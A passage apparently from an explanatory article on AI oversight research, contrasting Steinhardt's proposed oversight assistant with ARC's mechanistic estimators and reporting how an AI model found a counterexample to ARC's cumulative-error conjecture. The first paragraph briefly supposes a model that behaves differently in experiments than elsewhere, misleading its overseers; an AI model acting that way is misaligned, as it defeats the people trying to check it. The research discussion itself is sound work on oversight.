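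Developers would instead train Steinhardt's assistant on a large collection of experiments on the model it oversees, then on oversight tasks with verified answers. The assistant would therefore generalise from observed behaviour, which ARC forbids its estimators to do when they analyse a model. Steinhardt wants answers that people can justifiably trust, but a model that behaved differently in experiments than elsewhere might mislead both the assistant and the experimenters.

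ARC has its own difficulty with trust, because "mechanistic" still has only an informal definition. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (4 December 2026), Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported on an attempt to find a formal substitute. A sampler's squared error after t runs is proportional to 1/t, so the running total of its squared errors grows without limit, as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … does. They conjectured that some mechanistic estimator can always keep this total finite, which requires its error to fall slightly faster than a sampler's. AI systems could then have searched for estimators with a finite total, without anyone having to judge at each step whether a method was mechanistic.

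Hilton and colleagues found such estimators for several problems, including random logic formulas. An internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to a precise version of the conjecture, and ARC verified it in the proof checker Lean. The general conjecture is now very likely false. The substitute had another weakness, because quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which isn't mechanistic, often keeps the total finite too. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, and the researchers call it only a small setback for their wider programme.

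The work took about a person-year, and Hilton and colleagues now consider it a strategic mistake. They think they should have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of settling this kind of formal problem. They have since put more effort into conceptual work, which is harder to hand over to AI when nobody can write down what a correct answer would look like.
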